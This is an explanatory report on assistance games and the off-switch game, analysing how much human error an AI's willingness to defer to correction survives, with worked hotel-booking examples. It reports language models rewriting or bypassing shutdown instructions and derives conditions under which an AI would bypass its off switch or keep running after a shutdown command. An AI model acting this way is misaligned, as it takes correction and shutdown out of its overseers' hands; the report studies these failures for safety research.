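# Whether an AI that asks people what its objective should be stays safe when those people make mistakes

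## An AI that does not know its objective and asks people

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI system working toward one goal that only the person knows. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell published the best-known version in 2016 and proposed it as a foundation for safe AI. Designers who follow it leave the AI unsure of the goal and let it learn from people, who can answer its questions, correct it and switch it off. The best-known results assume that people answer well, but real people are often careless or badly informed, and sometimes they have their own motives for the answers they give.

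### Fixed objectives and the off switch

An objective, or utility function, is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Most AI follows what Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model: people supply the objective, and the machine looks for actions that make the number high. This is harmless in a board game, where the rules define winning, but in other settings the designer has to foresee everything that matters and weight it correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) borrows a textbook example of a badly chosen objective, in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot each time it cleans up dirt. The best plan under that objective is to clean up the dirt, dump it out and clean it up again, forever. A more capable machine would still have this problem, and would find such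 plans faster.

The same logic gives the machine a reason to resist shutdown, even if nobody programs it to value survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Russell's summary: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose a robot's objective counts only delivered cups of coffee. If somebody switches the robot off on the way to the café, the count stays at zero, so a plan that begins by disabling the switch scores better than one that leaves it working. Disabling the switch has no such advantage if the person would press it only when shutdown raises the robot's score.

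Some recent behaviour by language models fits the argument. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models let the shutdown happen. Others, including such leading 2025 models as Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrote or bypassed the shutdown instruction at least some of the time and carried on working. It is harder to say whether the coffee argument explains this, because a language model contains no written-out objective to inspect.

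### Russell's three principles

Russell's alternative, from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, rests on three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine does not know what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

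Russell counts choices, commands, requests and permissions as behaviour, along with inaction and the things people build. The machine does not adopt the desires it learns about. A robot that watches someone in the morning can work out that she would like coffee, and its designers hope it will then bring her some without wanting coffee itself.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example of Russell's that shows how the principles fit together. Rob, an AI assistant, can book Alice into an expensive hotel but does not know whether she would love it or resent the bill. Rob's *prior*, the belief it holds before Alice has given any answer, is that the utility of booking is equally likely to fall anywhere from −40 to 60, where 0 is the value of doing nothing. The *expected utility* of booking, the probability-weighted average over this range, is 10. If Rob could only choose between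 booking and doing nothing, it would book, since 10 is more than 0, despite a 40% chance that Alice would be unhappy.

Uncertainty alone has not yet changed what Rob does. If no further evidence about Alice's wishes could ever reach Rob, it would act on the average and behave exactly like a machine with the number 10 written into it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* makes the general point that uncertainty about the objective changes what a machine does only when people can still supply information, which is why the third principle matters so much. Even then, the machine's behaviour can only be as good as its interpretation of that information.

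### The assistance game and one turn of its loop

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this idea as a game between a human and an AI, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The game consists of a set of situations the world can be in, the actions open to each player, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a set of possible objectives, one of which (written θ) is the true one. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior from which it is drawn. At every step, both receive the same numerical reward, which depends on the situation, both players' actions, and θ. A solution is a pair of strategies, one per player, that maximizes the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

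Because the players share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the AI gains by learning, so nobody has to add teaching or learning as a separate goal. The same authors also prove that the best pair of strategies can depend on only the present situation and the AI's current belief about θ, rather than the full history. In the basic game, the human knows θ exactly and chooses rationally. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) were among those who later dropped the assumption of rationality, in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

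Rob starts each turn of the loop with the prior. It asks Alice whether to book a particular hotel, and she says no. Rob then updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible utility by the probability that Alice would have said no if that were her true utility, then rescales the results so they add up to one. The updated belief is called the *posterior*.

How much Alice's answer changes Rob's belief depends on how reliable Rob assumes she is. If Rob treats her answers as always right, her "no" rules out every value above zero, leaving an even spread from −40 to 0 with an average of −20. If Rob instead assumes that one in ten of her answers is reversed, the same "no" leaves a chance of about 14% that she would have enjoyed the hotel, and the average is about −13. Her answer is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what Rob's designers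 assumed about her.

After Rob acts, Alice can still correct it, for example by cancelling the booking or switching Rob off. A correction is more evidence about θ, and a well-made assistant learns more from it than just to stop. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help players build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. In one case, it built the walls too high, and the player broke a single block. The assistant then inferred the intended height and removed the other surplus blocks.

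An AI *defers* when it proposes an action and then does what the human decides, whatever it believes by then. Rob could instead ask without deferring, which would mean hearing "no", updating its belief, and booking the room anyway because the average was still above zero. The *off-switch game* simplifies the model to isolate this issue. In its single step, the AI may act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and leave the decision to the human.

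### Ways for an answer to be wrong

Russell illustrates the gap between what people do and what they want with a chess player who loses after making a bad move. An observer who assumed that the player was perfectly rational would have to conclude that the player wanted to lose. To avoid such conclusions, an AI needs some account of how people make mistakes. They do so in at least five ways, which call for different remedies.

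The least harmful kind of error is *noise*, which has no consistent direction. For example, Alice might tap the wrong button on her phone, or Rob's microphone might garble a "yes" into a "no". Over questions about twenty hotels, such slips tend to cancel out. Researchers often model people as *noisily rational*, meaning they choose better options more often and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

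*Bias* is error with a constant direction, and more answers do not remove it. Alice may flinch at any high price on a screen and turn down expensive hotel rooms that she would have been glad to pay for on the evening itself. If she refused twenty times, all twenty refusals would come from the same quirk, and an AI that treated them as independent evidence would wrongly become very confident that she dislikes good hotels.

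Alice can also reason well from wrong or missing facts. She approves the hotel without knowing that builders start drilling under the window at 6 a.m., which Rob may have read in the reviews. Her answer reflects her wishes about the hotel she imagines. Asking her again or modelling her slips better would not help much, because somebody has to tell her about the drilling.

In the cases so far, Alice's answers were at least her own, but Rob can influence them because it chooses the questions. It can show her the hotel lobby at sunset and leave the price for the last screen. It can also change her preferences over time. If it books expensive hotels for a year, Alice may come to want them. Russell worries that a machine might subtly change a person's surroundings to mould her preferences until they are easier to satisfy. The machine would then score well on its stated objective, and her later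 answers would all indicate that it was doing a good job.

The last problem is self-interest. Suppose Alice's employer pays for the trip and has told Rob to spend only what the work requires. Alice says that she needs the suite with the terrace to prepare her talk. Her answer is not a mistake, since it serves her well, but it misleads Rob about what the employer wants. This problem arises mostly when the AI serves more than one person. Benavoli and colleagues prove that in several variants of the game with a single human, the human gains nothing by lying, which makes sense because the machine is working for her. When an AI acts for several people, whoever answers its questions can steer it toward their own goals, some of which may be cruel.

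### The designers are people too

The designers of an AI that learns its objective still decide which objectives it considers possible, how likely each one is at the outset, and what it assumes about how people's answers relate to what they want. A wrong assumption in any of these is a *misspecification*. If Rob's designers never considered that a guest might care about quiet, Rob has no way to represent that preference and may attribute Alice's refusal of a noisy hotel to its price. If they gave a possibility zero probability, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever Alice says.

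*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a small example in which a robot builds the wrong shape even though the human makes no mistakes. The two take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. The robot interprets each of her moves as if she were building alone. At a certain half-built stage, a block on the side is the only good next move toward her shape, but it is also one of two equally good moves toward the other shape. A side block therefore favours her shape by at most two to one. If the robot started with more than two-thirds of its belief on the wrong shape, this evidence is too weak to change which shape it thinks is more likely, and it completes the wrong one whatever she does. The robot fails because of its prior and because it does not allow for the possibility that she chose a move to tell it something.

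Making the AI more uncertain only partly solves the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that an overconfident AI will be hard to correct, but an underconfident one will not be much use. Neth adds that the approach was meant to spare people from having to write down human preferences correctly in advance, yet writing down a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard.

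### Two tests of safety

"Safe" can mean two things here, and an AI can be safe in one sense but not the other. The first is that the AI *accepts correction*, which means it lets people change it or switch it off and does not work against their attempts. Many authors call such an AI *corrigible*. The second is that the result is good for people.

An AI can defer to people and still bring about bad consequences. Rob proposes the hotel with the drilling and waits for Alice's answer. Alice, who has not heard about the builders, approves, and Rob books it. Rob would not have booked the hotel if she had objected, but she still has a miserable night. Neth therefore treats deference as a plausible minimum for preventing harm, but not as enough to make the consequences good.

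For the reverse case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. A car that ignores the child's grabbing hands and drives safely to school serves the child well, even though it refuses the child's correction. Few people would object to this, but the same reasoning would let a machine overrule adults if it estimated that their judgement was poor.

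Russell's principles include only one of these tests. They require the machine to satisfy people's preferences, but not to accept correction. Its reason to accept correction has to come from its uncertainty about those preferences, and it has that reason only as long as it treats people's commands as good evidence of what they want. The off-switch theorems show how much human error is possible before the machine loses that reason.

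### Language models are built differently

Companies make today's AI assistants differently. Developers first train a network on a large amount of text, then on examples of good responses, and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a common form of RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and training pushes the assistant toward answers that the second model rates highly. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that this procedure does not encourage the assistant to stay uncertain about what the user wants, and that training it to give highly rated single replies discourages it from asking. Raters can also be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, which rewards deception.

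Theorems about assistance games do not automatically apply to language models. They concern an agent that holds a probability distribution over objectives, updates it by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such rules. A language model may well ask a clarifying question or stop when told to, but to apply the theorems, someone would have to show that it does so for the reasons the theorems assume.

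The Minecraft assistant is the most ambitious attempt so far to train an assistance game at scale. Earlier studies had fewer than twenty possible goals, and this one had more than 10^400. In a trial with human players, the assistant significantly cut the number of actions they needed to finish a house, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human partner. The paper also sketches a similar way to train language models, but that remains a proposal. The assistant needed a model of how people behave while building, and the models that worked best combined planning with imitation of real players. Mistakes in this setting are easy to undo, since a player can break a misplaced block.

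## How much human error the AI's willingness to defer survives

An AI's actions can be hard to undo, so it matters whether it waits for people to decide before it acts. The off-switch game reduces this to a single choice, which is unrealistic but lets us calculate how often a person can be wrong before an AI built to serve her stops waiting for her answer.

### The payoffs

In the game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI moves first. It could take one particular action, such as booking Alice's hotel, which is worth U to the human. U can be positive or negative, and doing nothing is worth 0. The human knows U, while the AI has only a probability distribution over its possible values. Both players receive the same payoff:

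| The AI's choice | The human lets it go ahead | The human switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the action and defer | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The option of acting at once includes every way of bypassing the human, such as disabling the switch, so her decision changes the payoff only if the AI defers.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead. The AI's incentive to defer, written Δ, is the expected value of deferring minus the expected value of the better alternative:

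Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here E[…] is an average over the AI's belief about U. If Δ is positive, the AI defers. If Δ is negative, the AI acts when E[U] is above zero and switches itself off when it is below zero.

The AI's incentive to defer can be positive only if the human's decision depends on U. Suppose she pressed the switch 30% of the time regardless of the action's value. Deferring would then yield 70% of E[U], which is never better than the larger of E[U] and 0, so the AI would have no incentive to defer to her.

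### A perfectly rational human

Now suppose that the human always allows a good action and always stops a bad one. If U is positive, she approves and the payoff is U, as if the AI had acted at once. If U is negative, she refuses and the payoff is 0, as if the AI had switched itself off. Deferring matches the better alternative in every case, and the AI does not have to know which one that is. On average, deferring is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the AI gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

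The advantage of deferring, Δ, depends on two quantities. The expected gain from the good cases, G, is the probability that U is positive times its average value when it is. The expected loss from the bad cases, L, is the probability that U is negative times the average size of the loss. Acting at once is worth G − L, and deferring to a perfectly rational human is worth G. Deferring therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by G, so Δ is the smaller of L and G.

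In the hotel example, Rob believes the value of booking is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking is good with probability 60% and is then worth 30 on average, so G is 18. It is bad with probability 40% and is then worth −20 on average, so L is 8. Booking at once is worth 10, and asking Alice is worth 18. Neth adds a version in which Rob is much more confident and the values run from −10 to 90. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob still has a reason to ask, but he gains only half a unit of utility by doing so.

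An AI that is certain of U has no reason to ask, because the human can only confirm the choice it would have made or get it wrong. If U is positive, deferring lowers the expected payoff by U times the probability that she wrongly refuses, so Δ = −U(1 − π(U)). If U is negative, deferring lowers it by the size of the loss times the probability that she wrongly approves, so Δ = U·π(U). (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues swap these two formulas, which does not affect their conclusion.) In both cases Δ is never above zero, and it equals zero only if she makes no mistake. An AI that is certain of the objective will therefore defer only to a perfectly rational human.

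The same pattern appears when the AI has to learn the utilities from data. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes 1,000 simulated games in which the AI received 30 noisy choices between pairs of options and then had to act, defer or do nothing. An AI that kept only its best estimate of the utilities never deferred. Three others kept an approximate probability distribution, and the quality of the approximation made little difference. The paper concludes that designers should avoid models that give no measure of their own uncertainty, including ordinary neural networks.

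The proof depends on what the AI assumes about the human, whether or not that assumption is true. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, point out that an AI which wrongly assumes people are perfectly rational still defers to them. But if a person carelessly approves a plan with a hidden flaw, the AI takes the approval as proof that the plan is good and carries the false lesson into later decisions. It still accepts correction, but its results are worse. Neth also doubts that designers could deliberately build such an AI and have it be useful enough to deploy. An AI that assigned zero probability to people sending misleading signals would do badly at tasks such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

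### A human who makes random mistakes

An AI with a realistic picture of people has to weigh what it learns from them against the risk that they are wrong. For the case in which the AI's belief about U follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the incentive to defer in their second theorem:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

The symbols have these meanings:

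- μ is the mean of the AI's belief about U, and |μ| is its size without the sign. A large |μ| means that the AI expects the action to be clearly good or clearly bad.
- σ² is the variance of that belief, which measures how uncertain the AI is.
- π′ is the slope of π. It measures how much more likely the human is to approve when the action gets slightly better. E[π′] is the average slope over the values the AI thinks possible.
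- C is the event that the human corrects the AI by overriding its best guess. If μ is positive, she does so by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, she does so by letting the action go ahead. Pr(C) is the probability of this.

When U is normally distributed, the average of π(U)·U equals μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. The AI's best alternative to deferring is worth μ if μ is positive and 0 otherwise. In both cases, subtracting that value from the average gives the formula σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

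The first term is what the AI gains because corrections depend on U, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they came at random. Suppose μ is 10, σ is 30 and the human is perfectly rational. Her approval probability jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so E[π′] is the height of U's bell curve at that point. The gain is about 11.3 and the loss about 3.7, so Δ is about 7.6. With σ at 10, Δ drops to about 0.8, and with σ at 5 it is only about 0.04. If the human flips a coin instead, π′ is zero and she overrides the AI half the time, so Δ is −5 however uncertain the AI is.

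E[π′] can also be negative, which means that the human is, on average, more likely to refuse an action the better it is, as she might be if she had mixed up the two buttons. Neither term can then be positive, so the AI never defers. Her answers would still contain information, since the AI can learn as much from somebody who is always wrong as from somebody who is always right. But deferring commits the AI to doing what she decides, so it cannot act on that information by doing the opposite. A positive average slope is necessary for deference but not sufficient, because the gain still has to outweigh the loss.

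To model a noisily rational person, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

At β = 0 she never errs, and as β grows her decision approaches a coin flip. The average slope is 1/β times the average of π(1 − π). The term π(1 − π) is largest when her decision is hardest to predict, so an AI has little reason to consult someone who almost always gives the same answer.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, while deferring to a perfect human has an expected value of 8. Human error rises with β. At β = 5, the human is wrong about 12% of the time, so deferring yields 0.8 × 10 × 0.88 − 0.2 × 10 × 0.12, or about 6.8, and the AI defers because this is more than 6. At β = 10, she is wrong about 27% of the time, so deferring yields only about 5.3 and the AI acts without her.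 The AI stops deferring when β exceeds about 7.2, where she is wrong 20% of the time.

In this model, people are most reliable when the most is at stake. If the action were worth +100 or −100 and β were still 10, the human would be wrong only about once in 22,000 decisions, and the AI would defer. Benavoli and colleagues find something similar for a human who cannot tell two options apart when their utilities are too close. Even an AI that is certain of the utilities loses nothing by deferring to her if the difference is large enough for her to notice.

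This would be reassuring if people made fewer mistakes about bigger decisions. They may well make fewer careless mistakes. But a person who lacks an important fact or cannot follow a technical plan does not become better informed just because more depends on her answer.

### A limit on the error rate

A flat error rate removes the link between stakes and accuracy. Suppose that Alice gives the opposite of the right answer with probability ε, whatever the action is worth. If Rob defers, it collects the gain from the good cases only when she answers correctly and suffers the loss from the bad cases only when she does not. Deferring is worth (1 − ε)G − εL. This is at least as much as acting at once, G − L, if ε is no more than L/(G + L). It is at least as much as switching off if ε is no more than G/(G + L). Rob therefore defers only if

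ε ≤ min(G, L)/(G + L)

The limit can never exceed 50%. With hotel values from −40 to 60, G is 18 and L is 8, so Rob tolerates an error rate of up to 8/26, or about 31%. With values from −10 to 90, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so the limit is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. The 1.2% comes from Neth. The general formula, the 31% and the other limits in the table are this report's own calculations.

| Rob's belief about the value of booking | Chance that booking is bad | Highest error rate at which Rob defers |
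|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 31% |
| −20 to 40 | 33% | 20% |
| −10 to 30 | 25% | 10% |
| −5 to 25 | 17% | 3.8% |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 1.2% |

In the first four rows, the expected value of booking stays at 10 and only Rob's uncertainty changes. As the range narrows, a bad outcome becomes less likely and less severe, so L shrinks quickly. Alice protects Rob from L when she answers well, but she puts G at risk when she answers badly, and G stays large. As Rob becomes more confident, the benefit of her good answers shrinks relative to the harm from her bad ones. For any error rate above zero, Rob stops deferring once he is confident enough.

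If the good and bad outcomes are equally large, as in the +10 and −10 example, an AI that is 80% sure its action is good defers only to a person who is right at least 80% of the time. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) frames the game in much the same way, as the AI's choice between trusting its own belief and trusting the human to pick the better action.

The type of error matters a great deal. By the same kind of arithmetic, the confident Rob of the last row would go on deferring to a noisily rational Alice until β reached about 6.6. She would then answer wrongly nearly 8% of the time, more than six times the limit for flat errors. Most of her mistakes would concern hotels with a value close to zero, so they would do little harm.

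An AI that learns from people becomes more confident over time, as intended. In a comment on the post he wrote with Freedman, Gleave says that an AI that has learned all it can may have no uncertainty left, and so no reason to accept correction. He allows that this may be acceptable if the AI has learned the person's preferences perfectly. But if it is equally confident in a wrong conclusion, the person's objections no longer change what it does.

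Designers could try to make the AI's willingness to defer survive more human error by making the AI less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the AI first receives a noisy reading of what a customer wants. The AI created the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Adding uncertainty beyond that point strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it created. The loss was steeper when the AI had more actions to choose from, since an overly uncertain AI is also worse at choosing what to propose. The researchers expect this to make human oversight harder to secure as the AI's decisions become more complex.

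### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

The limit above assumes that people are as likely to say no to a good hotel as they are to say yes to a bad one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption and allows the AI's belief to have any shape. In this version, the AI's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those two cases.

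The AI prefers deferring to acting at once if G times the chance of a wrong refusal is less than L times the chance of a correct one. This condition follows the paper's proof, because the printed theorem and its corollary contain misprints. For Neth's confident Rob, G is 81 times as large as L, so Rob stops deferring if Alice turns down one good hotel in fifty, even if she catches every bad one. But Rob goes on deferring if she approves half of the bad hotels, as long as she never turns down a good one.

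A confident AI will therefore defer to a supervisor who approves nearly everything and bypass one who is slightly too cautious. This is bad for safety, because a careful supervisor will probably refuse a few good plans. It also means that an AI's willingness to defer is a poor indicator of how much protection its supervisor provides.

Wängberg and colleagues model an error-prone person as someone who is sometimes rational and sometimes does her best to minimize her own utility. They do this to treat her as a player in the strict sense of game theory, where every player is rational. Benavoli and colleagues object that people do not behave like that, and that the AI in this version never learns her preferences. The first objection does not affect the calculations, because with only two options the wrong choice is also the worst one. The assumption would matter with three or more options, since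 most mistakes are not the worst possible choice.

Wängberg and colleagues overstate their result when they present their five numbers as enough for any pattern of human error. Their calculation multiplies the chance of a correct answer by the average value of a good action, which works only if mistakes are equally likely for slightly good and very good actions. A noisily rational person makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, so the formula overstates the harm she does and predicts that the AI will stop deferring at a lower error rate than it actually would.

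### Deferring and merely listening

Rob may refuse to ask even though asking carries no penalty in this game. Neth explains this by distinguishing deferring from learning. If Rob could listen first and then choose freely, it would never expect to do worse by listening, but when it defers, it gives up that choice.

If Alice makes mistakes 2% of the time and says no to the confident Rob, the chance that she would have enjoyed the hotel is still about 16%. A good hotel is worth 45 on average and a bad one −5, so booking after a no is still worth about 2.8. Rob would therefore book whatever she said, which makes him no safer than an AI that never asked. Listening to her is worth 40, the same as booking at once, while deferring to her is worth slightly less, about 39.7.

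After a refusal, booking is still worthwhile if εG is greater than (1 − ε)L, which means ε is above L/(G + L). Rob stops deferring at the same limit. In the one-step game, these two limits match for every pattern of human error. The AI defers only when its updated belief would lead it to follow either answer anyway, so the game never makes it obey a refusal that it would judge to be mistaken. Yet people want an off switch mainly for cases where the AI is confident and wrong, which is when it has the least reason to leave the switch alone.

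### Whether refusing to defer is a fault

Rob may be right not to ask. If Alice gives the wrong answer one time in fifty and Rob's belief about the hotel is accurate, she will be better off on average when he books without asking. An AI that sometimes disobeys an error-prone person can serve her better than one that always obeys. Neth accepts this for an AI with a reasonable prior, but objects that an AI with a strange prior would find the same argument equally convincing. Once Alice's answers can mislead, whether she can step in at all depends on the AI's prior, which is very hard to write down correctly.

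His higher-stakes example, taken from Russell, is an AI with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The AI is fairly confident that people would accept the trade and knows that their answers are not perfectly reliable, so it goes ahead without asking. Most people would want to be consulted about this even if the AI's calculation was correct given what it believed.

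The example is more convincing for some types of error than for others. If people were noisily rational, they would almost never be wrong about something as important as the colour of the sky, and the AI would defer unless it was close to certain. Neth's example needs errors that persist when the stakes are high. He suggests they could come from lies, self-deception, strategic answers, or a noisy channel that garbles yes into no. The noisy channel is the easiest to deal with, because repeating the question reduces its errors but does nothing about self-deception or lies. If each of Alice's answers had an independent 2% chance of being wrong and Rob asked her three times, the majority would be wrong only about 0.12% of the time. That is well under the 1.2% limit, so Rob would defer to the majority answer.

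Neth argues that an AI which defers in nearly every case is not good enough, because a single failure can be irreversible and because misleading answers are common, so there is no good reason to expect failures to be rare. The second reason is weaker. How often an AI fails to defer depends on how often it is confident in a belief while the person's error rate is above the limit, and Neth does not estimate that for any real system. But the burden of proof is on whoever claims that the approach is provably safe, and a proof that allows for exceptions needs some bound on them.

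### Costly questions and repeated rounds

The analysis so far has ignored the time Alice spends reading the proposal and thinking about it while Rob waits. If each question reduces the value of the outcome by c, deferring to a perfect human is worthwhile only when c is less than both G and L. With values from −40 to 60, Rob would ask as long as c was no more than 8. With values from −10 to 90, it would stop asking once c rose above 0.5.

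If asking has a cost c, the AI tolerates less human error before it stops deferring. With a flat error rate, the limit becomes (min(G, L) − c)/(G + L), so a cost of 2 lowers the first limit from 31% to 23%. Asking three times gains the confident Rob only about 0.45, so it would not be worthwhile if each question cost a quarter of a unit. Benavoli and colleagues prove that with any cost, an AI that is certain of the objective never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. They conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalize the AI for communicating with them.

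Freedman and Gleave consider a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but would be so tiresome that nobody would use it. A robot that weighs the value of asking against the inconvenience will sometimes act without asking. Whether it still accepts correction depends on the definition. In the off-switch game, acting without asking counts as bypassing the human, even though this robot would still stop if its owner told it to.

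They also let the game run for many rounds, which creates a problem even with a perfect human. In their example, there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth +1. The AI proposes the bad action in the first round, and the human tells it to shut down. The AI correctly infers that the action was not good, but shutting down would also end its chance to try the other one. So it stays on, does nothing that round, and proposes the other action in the next.

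Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait". If she tells the AI to shut down when she could have said "wait", she must think that nothing worth doing remains, so the AI has no reason to resist. But this works only if she gives the answer she means. Idling carries no penalty in their model, so an AI that even slightly suspected she had meant "wait" would have a reason to stay on and ask again.

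Longer games also make human error more likely, because the person may have to judge a whole plan with branches for different outcomes. Freedman and Gleave expect her error rate to rise with the size of the plan, and an AI that knows this will disregard her more often. They suggest asking her only about small, simple steps, but this requires many more questions and therefore more effort. A commenter on the post adds that small steps are not always easy to judge. For example, nobody can tell whether a string of bits sent over the internet is harmless just by looking at it.

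Freedman and Gleave suggest that corrigibility may "fail gracefully", because most of their AIs that fail pause or wait for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. This is a fair description of an AI that idles in the hope of a better proposal. It does not fit an AI that has stopped trusting human answers, such as Neth's confident Rob, who books the hotel straight away.

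### An AI that avoids information

The calculations so far also make strong assumptions about the AI. The argument for deferring resembles a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. An agent that receives free information before making a decision can always ignore the information, so it cannot expect to end up worse off. The theorem applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that real AI systems may not meet either condition.

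Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended one of them as a better description of how many people choose. An agent that follows such a theory may turn down free evidence because evidence is sometimes misleading and the agent gives that risk extra weight. Agents whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities rather than single numbers can also prefer to go without it. Neth concedes that it is reasonable to say designers should not build such agents, but many people are cautious in these ways and may want an AI that acts for them to share their caution.

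Neth's other argument applies even to an AI that maximizes expected utility. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real system can only approximate it. A sufficiently advanced AI would also know that it is a physical system whose updating might go wrong. If it gives any probability to that, it should refuse free information in some situations. Neth does not say how common these situations are. A small risk of a botched update would hardly matter to the first Rob, who gains 8 by consulting Alice. It could easily matter to the confident Rob, who gains only 0.5, so the problem is likely to appear where a little human error is already enough to stop the AI from deferring. The problem also affects only an AI that hears the answer and then decides for itself. If Alice's decision takes effect automatically, Rob does not need to update correctly.

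The basic game also assumes that the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were other sources, the AI might disable its switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide. For example, Rob could read Alice's old hotel reviews instead of asking her. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. This condition is hard to meet, since most useful assistants have access to records of what their users have said and done. The proof also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. When the AI has information that she lacks, it may not defer even if she is perfectly rational.

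### Strong and weak assumptions

Neth describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that an AI will be beneficial. Strong assumptions, such as perfect updating and perfect access to human preferences, lead to interesting theorems that may not apply to any AI people actually build, while weak assumptions cover more systems but prove little. He accepts that some set of assumptions in between might avoid both problems, but sees no particular reason to expect one while so little is known about what advanced AI will look like.

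The error-rate limit is an attempt at such a middle position. It allows people to be wrong and gives a definite condition under which the AI still defers. But to rely on it, designers would need to know how often people err on the question at hand, whether they err more by refusing or by approving, and how confident the AI is when it decides. That confidence changes as the AI learns, so an assistant that defers reliably in its first month could stop doing so in its second, even if its objective is the same and people make no more mistakes than before.

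## Learning an objective from answers that are noisy or biased

Rob's confidence depends on its model of human answers, which gives the probability of each answer for each thing Alice might want. If the model is wrong, Rob can become almost certain of something false even when it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

### Fifty answers to one question

Suppose Alice prefers quiet hotels to central ones. Rob starts with even odds on which she prefers and asks her fifty times over a few years of travel. Its designers assumed that each answer has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others.

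Under that assumption, Alice is four times as likely to say "quiet" if she prefers quiet hotels as she would be if she preferred central ones. Each "quiet" therefore multiplies the odds in favour of quiet by 4, and each "central" divides them by 4. Opposite answers cancel, so only the lead of one answer over the other matters. If a is the assumed share of right answers, then

odds = (a/(1 − a))^lead

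Now suppose that only 60% of her answers are right, because she taps them in while boarding a plane. Fifty answers then typically include 30 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so the right answers lead by ten. Rob calculates odds of 4^10, or about a million to one, that she prefers quiet hotels. An AI that knew her answers were 60% accurate would multiply by 1.5 instead of 4 and get 1.5^10, or about 58 to one. Rob has the right answer, but it puts its chance of being wrong at about one in a million, when the evidence supports a chance of about one in sixty.

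If only 40% of Alice's answers are right, the wrong answers will tend to outnumber the right ones. Perhaps Rob always asks during office hours, when Alice is thinking about the next morning's meeting and forgets how badly she sleeps above a busy street. She gives 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and Rob now puts the odds at a million to one that she prefers central hotels.

| Share of answers that are right | Typical result of 50 answers | Rob's odds, assuming 80% | Odds for an AI that knows the true share |
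|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 right, 10 wrong | 10^18 to 1 for the truth | 10^18 to 1 for the truth |
| 60% | 30 right, 20 wrong | 1,000,000 to 1 for the truth | 58 to 1 for the truth |
| 40% | 20 right, 30 wrong | 1,000,000 to 1 for the falsehood | 58 to 1 for the truth |

As the last row shows, a bias does no damage if the AI knows about it, because the AI can treat each answer as evidence for the opposite answer.

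Collecting more answers helps only against noise. With 100 answers and 60% of them right, the lead of right answers over wrong ones grows to about 20, and even the cautious AI reaches odds of more than 3,000 to one in favor of the truth. With only 40% right, Rob's confidence in the falsehood grows just as fast.

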